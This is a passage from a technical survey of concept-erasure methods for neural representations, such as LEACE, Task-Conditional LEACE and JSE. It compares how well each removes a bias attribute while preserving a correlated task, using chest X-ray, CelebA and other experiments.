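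The constraint also protects only the task that W describes. In the three-coordinate example, the model might also need x₃ itself. The correlation between x₃ and the frozen score x₁ + x₃ is 0.82 before erasure and 0.90 after LEACE, but only 0.45 after SPLINCE, because the magnified noise in x₁ outweighs x₃ in the score. Belrose and colleagues designed LEACE to change the whole representation as little as possible, which is a safer aim when a layer serves many purposes, as a language model's middle layers do.

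The second limitation Holstege and colleagues state is that no theory predicts when SPLINCE will outperform LEACE. They prove that the two are equal in one case, but for frozen and regularised readers the result depends on the weights, the penalty and the noise. Anyone planning to use SPLINCE can at least check the cosine c between the whitened directions first, because a high value means that SPLINCE will change the representation much more than LEACE would. In the worked example, c is 0.94 and the average squared change is about nine times as large.

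## What changes if the bias is erased within each task class?

Mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all make the average representations of the two bias groups equal across the whole dataset. When W and Z are correlated, every informative linear score then reveals Z within at least one task class. He and colleagues instead propose Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which removes the differences between bias groups within each task class and keeps the overall difference that follows from W alone.

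### How Task-Conditional LEACE works

For the chest X-rays, fitting the eraser takes four steps:

1. Split the images by diagnosis. In each class w, compute c_w, the covariance between X and the chest-tube label Z. It is a multiple of the difference between the average representations with and without a tube among images with that diagnosis.
2. Whiten the data, using the mean μ and covariance Σ of the whole dataset.
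3. Delete the directions S⁻¹c₀ and S⁻¹c₁ by an orthogonal projection.
4. Unwhiten.

The formula is the same as for LEACE,

r(x) = x − S P S⁻¹ (x − μ),

except that P now projects onto the space spanned by S⁻¹c₀ and S⁻¹c₁. LEACE deletes a single direction, which mixes c₀, c₁ and the task direction. TC-LEACE deletes c₀ and c₁ separately and has no reason to delete the task direction.

After erasure, the within-class part of the covariance decomposition is zero, so the difference between the bias groups' means is

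δ′ = β(ν₁′ − ν₀′).

This is the difference that would remain if X′ contained no information about Z beyond what W provides.

TC-LEACE is equivalent to LEACE with a two-part label. The first part is Z minus its class average for examples with W = 1, and 0 for all others. The second part is defined the same way for W = 0. LEACE's optimality result therefore applies to TC-LEACE, which changes X the least among affine maps that bring both within-class covariances to zero. TC-LEACE also removes signals that cancel in the overall average, so it deletes X in the earlier coin-flip (XOR) example, where LEACE deletes nothing.

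Fitting the eraser requires examples labelled with both W and Z, but applying it requires neither label because it uses the same matrix and shift for every input. A hospital can therefore process an X-ray before anyone has diagnosed it.

The guarantee covers only linear scores on the fitting data. TC-LEACE can still harm the task if c₀ or c₁ overlaps with the task direction after whitening, which happens when a network encodes the bias and the task in similar directions.

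### The worked example

In the two-coordinate example with β = 0.8, the first coordinate is W plus noise, so it doesn't covary with Z within a task class. Both c₀ and c₁ therefore point along the second coordinate, and TC-LEACE replaces only that coordinate with its best linear prediction from the first. With noise of 0.5, the output is (x₁, 0.3 + 0.4x₁). Along the first coordinate, the task class means are still 1 apart and the Z group means are still 0.8 apart. A frozen reader that used only the first coordinate gives the same scores as before.

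The table compares AUROCs. The column for the original representation uses whichever coordinate suits the purpose, and the last row is for an attacker who knows W.

| | Original | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting W | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Predicting Z overall | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Predicting Z within a task class | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

LEACE hides Z from anyone who sees only the representation, but someone who also knows W can still recover Z fairly well. After TC-LEACE, the representation predicts Z only because it predicts W, and it does so less well than W itself would (0.90).

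### The chest X-ray experiment

He et al. imagine a hospital that shares representations of its X-rays instead of the images, so that others can train detectors for collapsed lungs. If an X-ray shows a chest tube, the patient had an invasive treatment, and the recipients aren't permitted to know that.

They used the New Zealand dataset described earlier, in which β is about 0.77. It is suitable because experts marked the tubes and collapsed lungs on the images, and the documented training data of the networks they tested does not include it. The main network, RAD-DINO, was trained on other chest X-rays and represents each image with 768 numbers.

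They divided the patients into five folds and tested on each in turn. Of the remaining patients, they used 80% to fit the eraser and the task probes and 20% to train the attackers. Each attack used either logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data. To measure within-class leakage, they gave the attacker the true diagnosis and calculated its AUROC for detecting the tube separately among images with and without a collapsed lung. They averaged the two AUROCs, weighting each by its number of pairs.

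| AUROC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, selected attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube overall, attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

For linear probes, TC-LEACE cuts the loss of task performance from 0.176 to 0.042, a reduction of 76%. Its within-class leakage on new patients is practically the same as LEACE's, with a difference of −0.004 and a 95% interval from −0.021 to 0.014. This is a weaker result than the design suggests, because the method is meant to remove within-class information.

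The gain is also much smaller for recipients who can train a neural network. They lose 0.021 with LEACE and 0.015 with TC-LEACE.

LEACE does the most damage where the theory predicts it will. The next table shows how well the linear probe distinguishes images of two kinds of collapsed lung from images with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube.

| AUROC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
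| Collapsed lung without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Collapsed lung with a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |

The original probe detects treated lungs more easily, probably because it uses the tube as a cue. After LEACE, treated lungs are harder to detect than untreated ones, and the probe misses many of the patients who were ill enough to need treatment. TC-LEACE keeps the original order but halves the advantage of treated lungs. Some of the remaining drop in detection may therefore come from losing a shortcut that a good detector shouldn't use. The lost shortcut can't explain the whole drop, because detection of untreated lungs also fell, from 0.886 to 0.854, and no tube appears in any of the images compared.

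Two other networks, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, gave similar results. TC-LEACE cut the linear loss by about three quarters in both. Within-class leakage was slightly higher than with LEACE, by 0.025 and 0.023, and both intervals excluded zero. He and colleagues had decided in advance to accept any increase below 0.0785, the attack's noise level with shuffled tube labels. That margin is wide, at more than three times either increase.

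In a follow-up analysis, they fitted the erasers on the same representations that the hospital would release. With TC-LEACE, a linear attacker's AUROC for the tube then fell to 0.502 among images without a collapsed lung and 0.483 among those with one, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 for LEACE. A neural-network attacker reached 0.655 within a diagnosis with TC-LEACE and 0.740 with LEACE. So TC-LEACE hides more than LEACE when it doesn't have to generalise to new patients. When they retrained linear readers, SPLINCE's results were within 0.009 of LEACE's, as expected, because the two erasers have the same kernel.

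### Why common audits miss the leakage

A popular way to check whether Z has been erased is to train a linear probe for Z on the erased data and see whether it does better than chance. After LEACE, this probe is at chance by construction, so LEACE always passes the test.

A more demanding test compares how well the bias can be predicted by an attack on the representation and from the task label alone. A representation can pass this test and still reveal the bias within a task class, although passing is meant to show that the representation adds nothing to the label. In the X-ray data, the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. The attack after LEACE reached 0.804, so LEACE passes. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker who knew that diagnosis could still detect tubes from the representation with an AUROC of 0.771.

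The comparison fails because AUROC averages over every pair of one image with a tube and one without, and only about 20% of those pairs in this dataset share a diagnosis. LEACE disrupts the ranking of the other 80%, which lowers the average even if the attacker still ranks most of the same-diagnosis pairs correctly. The effect is more extreme in the worked example, where the overall AUROC for Z after LEACE is 0.51, far below the 0.90 that W alone allows, but the AUROC within each class is 0.81. The comparison is therefore informative only when an attack scores above the limit.

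An audit of this kind would also wrongly rank TC-LEACE below LEACE, even though the two leak equally within a diagnosis. The attacker without the diagnosis does better after TC-LEACE (0.857) than after LEACE (0.804) because TC-LEACE preserves the link between the tube and the diagnosis.

He and colleagues recommend giving the attacker the true task label, using both linear and nonlinear attackers, and reporting the AUROC separately for each task class. An AUROC of 0.5 would still not prove conditional independence, since a stronger attacker might succeed.

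### Orthogonalisation can add the bias back

A simpler correction passes the usual tests but made within-class leakage worse. Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, removed age, sex and race from representations of chest X-rays. They used linear regression to predict each coordinate of the representation X from these protected attributes, then subtracted the prediction. For a single binary attribute, this means subtracting each group's mean from its members. Unlike an eraser, this method requires Z for every new image.

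Erasure did very well on the usual tests. In one set of representations, the AUROC of a linear probe for sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507. The average AUROC for detecting diseases fell by at most 1.4% and in one case rose by 1.8%. Performance gaps between patient groups also narrowed in most comparisons.

When He and colleagues used the method to erase information about chest tubes, a neural network given the diagnosis detected the tubes better from the resulting representations than from the original ones.

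| Network | Original | After orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 |

This happens because the difference between the group means includes the task part, β(ν₁ − ν₀). Suppose a representation had only the first coordinate of the worked example, which is W plus noise and contains no information about Z within a task class. The group means would differ by 0.8. Orthogonalisation would subtract 0.8 more from each example with Z = 1 than from each with Z = 0, leaving the two groups 0.8 apart within each task class. With noise of 0.5, an attacker who knew W could then predict Z with an AUROC of 0.87.

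An eraser that computes X′ from X alone can't add information about Z that X did not have. Orthogonalisation can because it uses Z as an input. The damage grows with β, so the X-ray result doesn't show that Weber and colleagues' corrections for sex or race had the same effect. But their tests couldn't have detected such an effect.

### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

The X-ray data have only one value of β. To see how the results depend on β, He and colleagues chose 100 pairs of CelebA attributes in advance, with one attribute as W and the other as Z. They kept the 85 pairs for which all four combinations of labels were common enough. In these pairs, the size of β ranged from 0 to 0.68, with the strongest association between smiling and high cheekbones. They tested four general-purpose image networks on 161,840 photographs that they had set aside until the main experiment.

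Within-class leakage remained high after LEACE in all four networks, with average AUROCs between 0.860 and 0.900. LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original leakage above chance. Most of the remaining leakage was nonlinear, since linear attackers without the task label reached only 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs.

The comparison with the task label is more useful here than on the X-rays. With these values of β, the task label alone predicts Z with an AUROC of at most 0.84. Neural-network attackers averaged 0.86 to 0.90, so they would usually have exposed the leakage without access to W. The comparison fails mainly when the association is strong.

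TC-LEACE's benefit depends on the association in the same way. He and colleagues looked at the part of the linear probe's loss that comes from pairs of photographs with different values of Z, and divided the attribute pairs into thirds by the size of β.

| Association | Mean size of β | Change in this loss with TC-LEACE instead of LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.013 | 0.0003 to 0.0009 higher |
| Middle | 0.063 | Almost none |
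| Strong | 0.226 | 0.020 to 0.022 lower |

In the strong third, TC-LEACE removes about two thirds of the loss. In the weak third, it does very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes up to two directions instead of one and there is hardly any task part to protect.

Over all 85 pairs, this benefit was not statistically significant in the planned test. The p-values for the four networks were between 0.014 and 0.039, and each would be significant if it came from a single test. But the plan included twelve tests on CelebA, and if no effects exist, twelve independent tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The planned correction for multiple tests raised the p-values to between 0.056 and 0.109. The test also used only 356 of 1,000 bootstrap samples, because the others had too few photographs in some combination of labels.

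The failure is modest evidence against the method, since most of the pairs have associations too weak to expect any gain. The result for strongly associated pairs fits the theory and the X-ray results, but it comes from a descriptive breakdown rather than a planned test. The other half of the hypothesis, that TC-LEACE would not leak noticeably more than LEACE within a class, held easily. TC-LEACE's within-class AUROC was 0.004 to 0.009 lower than LEACE's.

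On real data from CelebA, the formula for the loss caused by LEACE predicted the loss from pairs with different Z to within about 0.003 on average, using only AUROCs from the original representations. It was less accurate on the X-rays, where it predicted 0.146 and the actual loss was 0.128. Anyone choosing between the two erasers can therefore estimate in advance whether LEACE will cause a large loss.

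### Penalising dependence during training

TC-LEACE edits a finished representation. Earlier methods pursue the same goal while the network is still learning, by adding a penalty for dependence between X and Z within each task class. The closest relative of TC-LEACE is the penalty by Pogodin and colleagues described earlier, which they call CIRCE (Conditional Independence Regression Covariance). It rests on an older theorem that X is independent of Z given W exactly when

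E[ g(X) · ( h(Z, W) − E[h(Z, W) | W] ) ] = 0

for all functions g and h with finite variance. The expression in the outer brackets is the part of h that W doesn't predict.

Since h depends only on the labels, one regression before training is enough. An equivalent version of the theorem also subtracts the predictable part from g, which would require a new regression every time X changes.

Checking every g and h is impossible, so CIRCE uses kernels, functions that measure how similar two values are. For every pair of examples in a training batch, it multiplies three similarities: between their representations, between their task labels, and between the remainders of their bias labels after the regression. The penalty is the average of these products, and training minimises the task loss plus a constant times the penalty.

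With binary labels and linear features, CIRCE's penalty scales c₀ and c₁ by their class's share of the data, then adds the squared lengths of the scaled vectors. So CIRCE gradually shrinks the same two vectors that TC-LEACE deletes in one step. With richer kernels, CIRCE also detects nonlinear dependence.

Pogodin and colleagues compared it with two other penalties. HSCIC needs three times as many regressions, most of them repeated for every batch. GCM measures only the covariance between the residuals from regressing X and Z separately on W.

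- **Simulated data.** In a simple case, all three made the prediction almost completely insensitive to changes in Z. The squared error rose from 0.0002 to about 0.2, since the network could no longer use Z. When W had 20 dimensions, HSCIC failed completely, and GCM gave up more accuracy than CIRCE for the same insensitivity.
- **Drawings of simple shapes.** The task was to predict a shape's vertical position. In training, the horizontal position was a more reliable clue than the noisy vertical one, but in the test it was useless. When the two positions had a linear relation, CIRCE and GCM did about equally well. With a nonlinear relation, CIRCE did best and GCM did poorly.
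- **Photographs of faces.** The network had to estimate the camera angle when the direction of the light was correlated with it. CIRCE had a small advantage over HSCIC, while GCM was numerically unstable.

These experiments use associations that the researchers built in, so they test whether the penalty works but not how much it matters in practice.

Hwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) replaced the kernels with an adversary in *Enforcing Conditional Independence for Fair Representation Learning and Causal Image Generation*. Within each task class, they shuffled the representations in a batch so that these no longer matched their bias labels. They then trained the encoder until two discriminator networks, one of which saw the bias label, separated real from shuffled representations equally well. On 1,270 photographs of faces, with sex as W and skin type as Z, balanced accuracy rose from 93.0%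 to 96.6%, and the average gap in true-positive rates between skin types fell from 11.5 to 5.0 points. An existing method that removes overall dependence on the average had a gap of 5.3 points, so the advantage of conditioning on W is uncertain.

The same network could also generate faces, which makes it easy to see what within-class erasure leaves behind. Hwa and colleagues noticed that the network still captured sex-related differences between skin types, such as the headwraps that many women in sub-Saharan Africa wear.

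### Work from 2025 and 2026

*DISCO* (2025) is a penalty of the same type that measures dependence by conditional distance correlation. This correlation compares distances between examples and, under suitable conditions, is zero exactly when X and Z are independent given W. It lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to use as a penalty than the corresponding covariance, which has no upper limit.

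A small penalty does not prove independence. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) describes CIRCE as useful in training but generally much worse as a test. If W has only a few possible values, testing is fairly easy, because an ordinary independence test within each class is enough. If W is continuous, there is typically only one example for each value, so any test has to assume that the relation changes smoothly with W. In one of the paper's examples, the thirtieth decimal place of W influences both other variables, which are independent given W but look dependent in any realistic test. In practice, false alarms come mostly from errors in estimating how the variables depend on W. An audit of within-class leakage is therefore much more trustworthy when the task is a yes-or-no diagnosis than when it is a continuous quality score.

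*Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) combines erasure with training in a system that compresses images and sends them over a noisy channel. The system fits a separate LEACE projection for each task class and refits them every five passes through the data, so that the encoder can't move the bias into directions that an old projection misses. The receiver doesn't have the task label, so it predicts the label and uses the prediction to choose a projection. TC-LEACE avoids this step by using the same map for every example.

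On CelebA, with smiling as W and gender as Z, refitting preserved a task accuracy of 86.3%, compared with 60.7% for projections fitted once after training. An attacker identified gender with 54.8% accuracy, below the 58.0% that Eid and colleagues say is possible from the task label alone. LEACE passed the same one-sided comparison on the X-rays, but so did Eid and colleagues' system without any protection, at 56.9%. Switching off all the privacy terms in their full system also left the attacker's accuracy unchanged at 55.3%. These results therefore give no reason to think that the erasure hides gender.

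*An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint* (Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund, 2025) is a theoretical study of the best possible representation without within-class leakage. It maximises the information about W when the overall dependence on Z must stay small, and finds closed-form solutions in some cases. It assumes that the data is related to Z only through W, which makes every representation of the data free of within-class leakage, so the hard part of the problem doesn't arise.

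### Rare combinations, other labels and unjust associations

The strong correlations that make TC-LEACE worthwhile also make it hard to fit, because few examples go against them. Only 170 of the X-rays show a tube without a collapsed lung, and TC-LEACE has to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from the roughly 100 of these available for fitting in each fold. By He and colleagues' approximation, the squared difference that remains between the groups on new data is about eight times as large among X-rays without a collapsed lung as the overall difference that remains after LEACE. The linear attacker was indeed more successful in that class after TC-LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608). The shortage also affects the audit, since the attackers had between one and nine images of a tube without a collapsed lung for validation. Collecting more of these images would help with both the fitting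 and the audit.

TC-LEACE has been tested only with two task classes and a binary bias. The formula extends to more classes, deleting up to one direction per class when Z is binary. The 28 occupations in Bias in Bios would require up to 28 directions, each estimated from the men and women in a single occupation, and some occupations have few of one or the other. A continuous task label, such as a quality score, has no classes to split the data into; CIRCE can handle that case but requires training the network. He and colleagues also retrained every task probe, so their results don't show how a frozen reader would perform. All their experiments use images.

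A more basic objection is that the association between W and Z may itself be the problem. Suppose doctors overlook a disease more often in women, so the records understate how common it is in women. If the recorded diagnosis is W, TC-LEACE preserves the difference β(ν₁′ − ν₀′), and a reader trained on the result will tend to repeat the doctors' mistake. LEACE would remove that difference from linear scores. But if the disease really is rarer in women, LEACE would remove a true difference and make the diagnoses worse, a concern that He and colleagues raise about erasing sex or race from medical representations. Each eraser does the same thing in both situations, because the recorded labels have the same covariance.

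## Can the removed direction be chosen to contain less of the task?

Any affine eraser that achieves linear guardedness, including SPLINCE, has to delete δ, the difference between the means of the two bias groups. This difference contains β times the task direction. To lose less of the task, an eraser has to delete a different direction or apply the deletion to fewer inputs. Holstege and colleagues observe that the earlier methods of this kind all give up linear guardedness.

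In the worked example with β = 0.8, the ideal direction to delete is the second coordinate, which is Z plus noise. Deleting it leaves the task as easy to predict as before, but Z remains predictable through W, as with Task-Conditional LEACE. That is acceptable if the aim is to stop a reader from relying on the bias, but not if Z must stay secret. This direction is hard to find in a real representation.

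### Rebalancing the data

In the covariance decomposition that He and colleagues use, the task part is p(1 − p)β(ν₁ − ν₀). The value of β depends on the examples used to fit the eraser, so researchers can set it to zero by weighting those examples. Each example gets the weight P(W)P(Z)/P(W, Z), which is the frequency its combination of labels would have if the labels were independent, divided by the combination's actual frequency.

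The task part then disappears, and δ becomes the average of the within-class differences between the bias groups. In the worked example, the common combinations get a weight of 0.56 and the rare ones 5, which changes δ from (0.8, 1) to the ideal (0, 1).

Reweighting the images makes the estimated direction noisier. In the chest X-ray data, each of the 170 images with a tube but no collapsed lung would count about seven times. Discarding images until all four combinations of tube and collapsed lung were equally common would leave only 680 of the 19,237.

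Rebalancing assumes that the bias groups within a task class differ only in the bias, instead of assuming that the bias is independent of the task. This can fail when the task label is coarse. For example, if collapsed lungs with a tube tend to be more severely collapsed than those without, the difference between the two groups also contains severity. Rebalancing also deletes only the average of the within-class differences, whereas Task-Conditional LEACE deletes each one. A bias signal that points in opposite directions in the two classes can cancel out in the average and survive rebalancing.

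*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) instead makes the bias and the task more correlated. The researchers skewed a dataset of tweets, then erased race, as reflected in dialect, from the tweets' representations. In one version, 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English. The trade-off between hiding race and keeping sentiment worsened as the skew increased. Their eraser is nonlinear, so the problem is not specific to differences of means.

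### Contrastive pairs

A contrastive pair consists of two versions of one input, such as a photograph with and without an added object. The average difference between their representations estimates the bias direction. Since every input appears once with each value of Z, β is zero by construction. The two versions also match in everything else, including severity and other details that a task label leaves out. Contrastive pairs need no task labels, but someone must be able to edit the bias without changing anything relevant to the task.

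If the edit also changes quality, the estimated direction again contains part of the task. In the paired data, β equals q, the share of pairs in which adding the bias turns W from 0 to 1 minus the share in which it turns W from 1 to 0. Suppose that lengthening the answers turns 20% of them from incorrect to correct. In the worked example, the estimated direction is then (0.2, 1), and deleting it lowers the AUROC for the task from 0.92 to 0.88. This is much better than the 0.64 after mean projection, but collecting more pairs won't remove the error.

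The error also biases a frozen reader. If the reader used only the first coordinate, its score becomes 0.96x₁ − 0.19x₂, which falls as length increases. If lengthening had made answers worse (q = −0.2), the sign of the x₂ term would flip and the score would rise with length.

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) compared directions estimated from pairs with directions estimated from ordinary labelled images. They added a green box to pictures of synthetic birds and a light reflection to photographs of skin lesions, then measured how closely each direction matched the change this caused in the representation. The table gives the average cosine, where 1 is a perfect match.

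| Estimate | Green box | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, pairs | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Difference of means, ordinary images | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Classifier weights, pairs | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Classifier weights, ordinary images | 0.04 | 0.33 |

Pairs have an advantage here because the change was measured on pairs, but they still matched it imperfectly. One reason is that an edit can have side effects. For example, the green box sometimes covered the bird's beak.

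### Joint subspace estimation

When pairs are unavailable, another option is to estimate the task direction as well and keep it out of the bias direction. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, replace independence with the assumption that the bias and task directions are at right angles. The labels may be correlated. The method, JSE, needs both labels for every fitting example and works in nested rounds:

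1. Fit two logistic regressions together, one predicting Z and one predicting W. Keep their weight vectors at right angles and minimise the sum of their losses.
2. Delete the task direction from a working copy of the representation and repeat step 1, until the newest task direction fails a test. The current bias direction is then at right angles to every task direction found.
3. Delete that bias direction from the real representation and start again, until the newest bias direction fails the test.

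A bias direction passes the test if it predicts the bias label Z significantly better than a constant guess does, and significantly better than it predicts the task label W. The test for task directions is the same with Z and W swapped. INLP uses only the first criterion, so it can delete a direction that mainly encodes the task. *TaCo* (2023) applies a similar idea without a test. It splits the representation into components and deletes those with the highest ratio of importance for the bias to importance for the task.

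The constraint works because tilting the bias direction towards the task forces the task direction to tilt away from the bias, which makes W harder to predict. In the worked example, the two effects cancel exactly and JSE finds the ideal direction, but they don't always cancel. If the second coordinate had twice the noise, a least-squares version of the fit would be off by three or four degrees.

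Holstege and colleagues tested JSE on image and text classifiers. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the bias is a water or land background. In CelebA, the task is to detect blond hair, and the bias is sex. In MultiNLI, the task is to detect whether the second sentence contradicts the first, and the bias is whether the second sentence ends in "!!". They erased the bias, retrained a linear classifier and tested it on data where the task and bias labels were uncorrelated. The table shows worst-group accuracy when these labels agreed on 90% of the training examples or, for the simulated data, when the underlying features had a correlation of 0.9.

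| Dataset | No erasure | INLP | LEACE | JSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.4% | 71.8% | 61.1% | 87.8% |
| CelebA | 55.3% | 57.4% | 59.6% | 74.4% |
| MultiNLI | 49.7% | 48.1% | 67.6% | 63.4% |
| Simulated | 68.4% | 47.1% | 51.0% | 80.3% |

When the training labels were uncorrelated, the four methods were within 0.3 points of each other on Waterbirds, so the differences with correlated labels come from the correlation. The errors after LEACE also follow the predicted pattern. Without erasure, the classifier was 92% to 98% accurate on the two common combinations of bird and background and 73% to 77% on the two rare ones. After LEACE, it was 61% to 79% accurate on the common combinations and 91% to 95% on the rare ones. After JSE, it was 89% to 92% accurate on all four.

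MultiNLI is the exception, where JSE was no better than LEACE at 80% agreement and worse at 90%. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning the language model made the two concepts overlap. However, JSE did well on MultiNLI in their version of Kumar and colleagues' test. They trained a model only on sentences without "!!", so erasing the marks should not reduce performance, and JSE was the only eraser that didn't reduce it.

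Anyone who has both labels could also reweight the classifier's training examples. Holstege and colleagues describe JSE as competitive with such methods but not better than them, and say its main purpose is interpretability.

### When the directions are not at right angles

In a further simulation, Holstege and colleagues set the angle between the true bias and task directions to 75 degrees. JSE still returned two perpendicular directions, so it deleted a little of the task and left a little of the bias. Its accuracy fell slightly but stayed above that of the other erasure methods. This is a mild test, because at 75 degrees, deleting the exact bias direction removes only 7% of the squared length of the task direction.

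Small samples cause a similar error when the correlation is strong, because many pairs of perpendicular directions fit the data about equally well. More data helps JSE but makes INLP worse, since INLP becomes more likely to detect that the task feature predicts Z and to delete it.

In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to many concepts. They fit a direction for every labelled attribute in CelebA and penalize angles between directions that differ from 90 degrees. A very large penalty would make the directions perpendicular but meaningless, so they monitor how well each direction still separates its concept. The directions became almost perpendicular with little loss of AUROC. But AUROC on correlated data is weak evidence that a direction is correct, because a direction for "beard" can score well by detecting men.

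Another option is to change the representation itself so that the two directions become orthogonal. *OSCaR* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2020) takes a gender direction and an occupation direction in word embeddings and rotates one until it is at right angles to the other. Words between the two directions rotate part of the way, and the parts of the embeddings outside the plane of those directions stay the same. The method needs only a short word list for each concept.

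The goal is to remove the link between "doctor" and "man" but keep the one between "matriarch" and "woman". Dev and colleagues tested both links with a model that judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the average probability the model assigned to the correct answer with GloVe embeddings.

| | Stereotypes: neither | Valid gender: implies | Valid gender: contradicts |
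|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.1% | 89.5% | 84.0% |
| One projection | 38.2% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| INLP | 49.9% | 74.8% | 62.4% |
| OSCaR | 40.0% | 84.5% | 74.7% |

OSCaR did better than a single projection on all three measures, but INLP removed more of the stereotypes. OSCaR also erases no information, because its rotation stretches some angles and compresses others without merging any. A nonlinear model could therefore undo the rotation completely.

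### Correcting the direction against concepts to keep

A task label describes only one thing to preserve, but an image generator has to preserve almost everything except the erased concept. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) therefore uses a few examples to describe what to keep. Its method, CARE, edits Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. For each word in a prompt, the model computes value vectors that carry the word's contribution to the image. An earlier method, AdaVD, deletes the unwanted concept's direction t from these vectors. But the direction for Snoopy, for example, also contains features that he shares with other cartoon characters.

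CARE records the value vectors of about six concepts to keep, called anchors, and stacks them as the rows of a matrix B. It then deletes the direction

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t,

where M is the number of anchors, I is the identity matrix and γ is a setting. The formula divides each part of t by γ plus the anchors' average squared length in that direction. Suppose t has two equal parts, one shared with the anchors (average squared length 1) and one unique to Snoopy (0). At γ = 0.2, the divisors are 1.2 and 0.2, so the unique part becomes six times as large as the shared one. A very large γ gives AdaVD's direction again. As γ approaches zero, d keeps only the part of t at right angles to all the anchors, and the edit leaves the anchors unchanged.

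CARE needs only the names of the target and the anchors, not a labelled dataset. By design, it leaves in place what the target shares with other concepts. It assumes that the anchors cover this shared part and that the target also has a distinctive part that they don't cover.

Upman and colleagues measured erasure by the CLIP score, which is lower when an image matches the erased concept's name less closely. They measured damage to other concepts by FID, a distance between the edited and original images. Erasing Bruce Lee lowered the CLIP score from 30.8 to 18.4 with CARE and to 20.7 with AdaVD. The FID for Tom Cruise was 5.9 with CARE and 13.1 with AdaVD.

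The method also failed in informative ways:

- **Too much protection.** With γ at 0.1 or below, Bruce Lee's CLIP score stayed near 30, so CARE erased almost nothing.
- **Anchors too close to the target.** Anchors related to Bruce Lee raised his score from 17.2 to 22.9 in a smaller test, because they protected part of his own identity.
- **Several targets at once.** When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey together, Mickey's score was 22.6, against 19.9 with AdaVD.

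FID and CLIP score sometimes rank the methods differently on preservation. After CARE erased Snoopy, Spongebob's FID was better than with AdaVD (7.4 against 8.6), but his CLIP score fell from 27.3 to 22.7, while AdaVD left it unchanged. The score was back at 27.2 when CARE erased Mickey as well, so the drop may be specific to one run, but it still makes the claim of better preservation less certain in this case.

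### Correcting only the affected inputs

Bareeva and colleagues keep the usual direction but apply the correction only where they expect the bias to matter. In their example, a model relies on hurdles to detect horses, and deleting the hurdle direction everywhere could also damage its detection of stripes, which it needs to recognise zebras.

Their starting point is a method called P-ClArC, which replaces x with

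x − v vᵀ(x − m),

where v is the bias direction, scaled to length 1, and m is the mean representation of inputs without the bias. This gives every input the same position along v. The reactive version, R-ClArC, first runs the model normally and checks a condition: the model predicts a class associated with the bias, a detector finds the bias in the input, or both. It corrects the input only if the condition holds.

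The table shows accuracy on images without the bias. In the bird dataset, ten background objects appeared only with one class. The skin dataset has naturally occurring plasters, pen marks and reflections. R-ClArC required both conditions here.

| Dataset and network | Original | P-ClArC | R-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic birds, ResNet18 | 93.3% | 3.6% | 93.3% |
| Synthetic birds, VGG16 | 91.8% | 4.6% | 91.8% |
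| Skin lesions, ResNet18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| Skin lesions, VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |

R-ClArC leaves most unaffected images alone, so its high accuracy on them is unsurprising. It is less clear whether R-ClArC corrects the affected ones. On the skin lesions, it reduced the share of VGG16's decision attributed to the region with the bias only from 18.3% to 17.2%, and P-ClArC reduced it only to 15.1%. When Bareeva and colleagues added a reflection to every test image, VGG16's accuracy was 20.1% without correction, 56.8% with P-ClArC and 27.4% with R-ClArC, whose conditions often failed to trigger the correction when they should have.

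Correlated labels would remain a problem even with a perfect detector. Suppose R-ClArC corrects exactly the examples with Z = 1 in the worked example, using the difference of means as v. A frozen reader of the first coordinate would then give examples with W = 1 and Z = 1, which are 90% of all positives, an average reading of 0.16 instead of 1. With a threshold of 0.5 and noise of 0.5, it would correctly classify only 19% of them, down from 84%. The ideal direction (0, 1) would leave the readings unchanged. Selective correction therefore protects unaffected inputs, but affected inputs still need a better direction, such as one estimated from pairs.

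R-ClArC also gives all corrected inputs exactly the same position along v, so anyone who sees the representations can tell which ones it corrected.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Assumption in place of independence | Labels or data needed | Leakage left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing | Within a task class, the bias groups differ only in the bias | W and Z | What W reveals about Z; signals that cancel across classes |
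| Contrastive pairs | The edit changes only the bias | Edited copies of inputs | What W reveals about Z; forms of the bias that the edit doesn't produce |
| JSE | Bias and task directions are at right angles | W and Z | What W reveals about Z; bias that overlaps with task directions |
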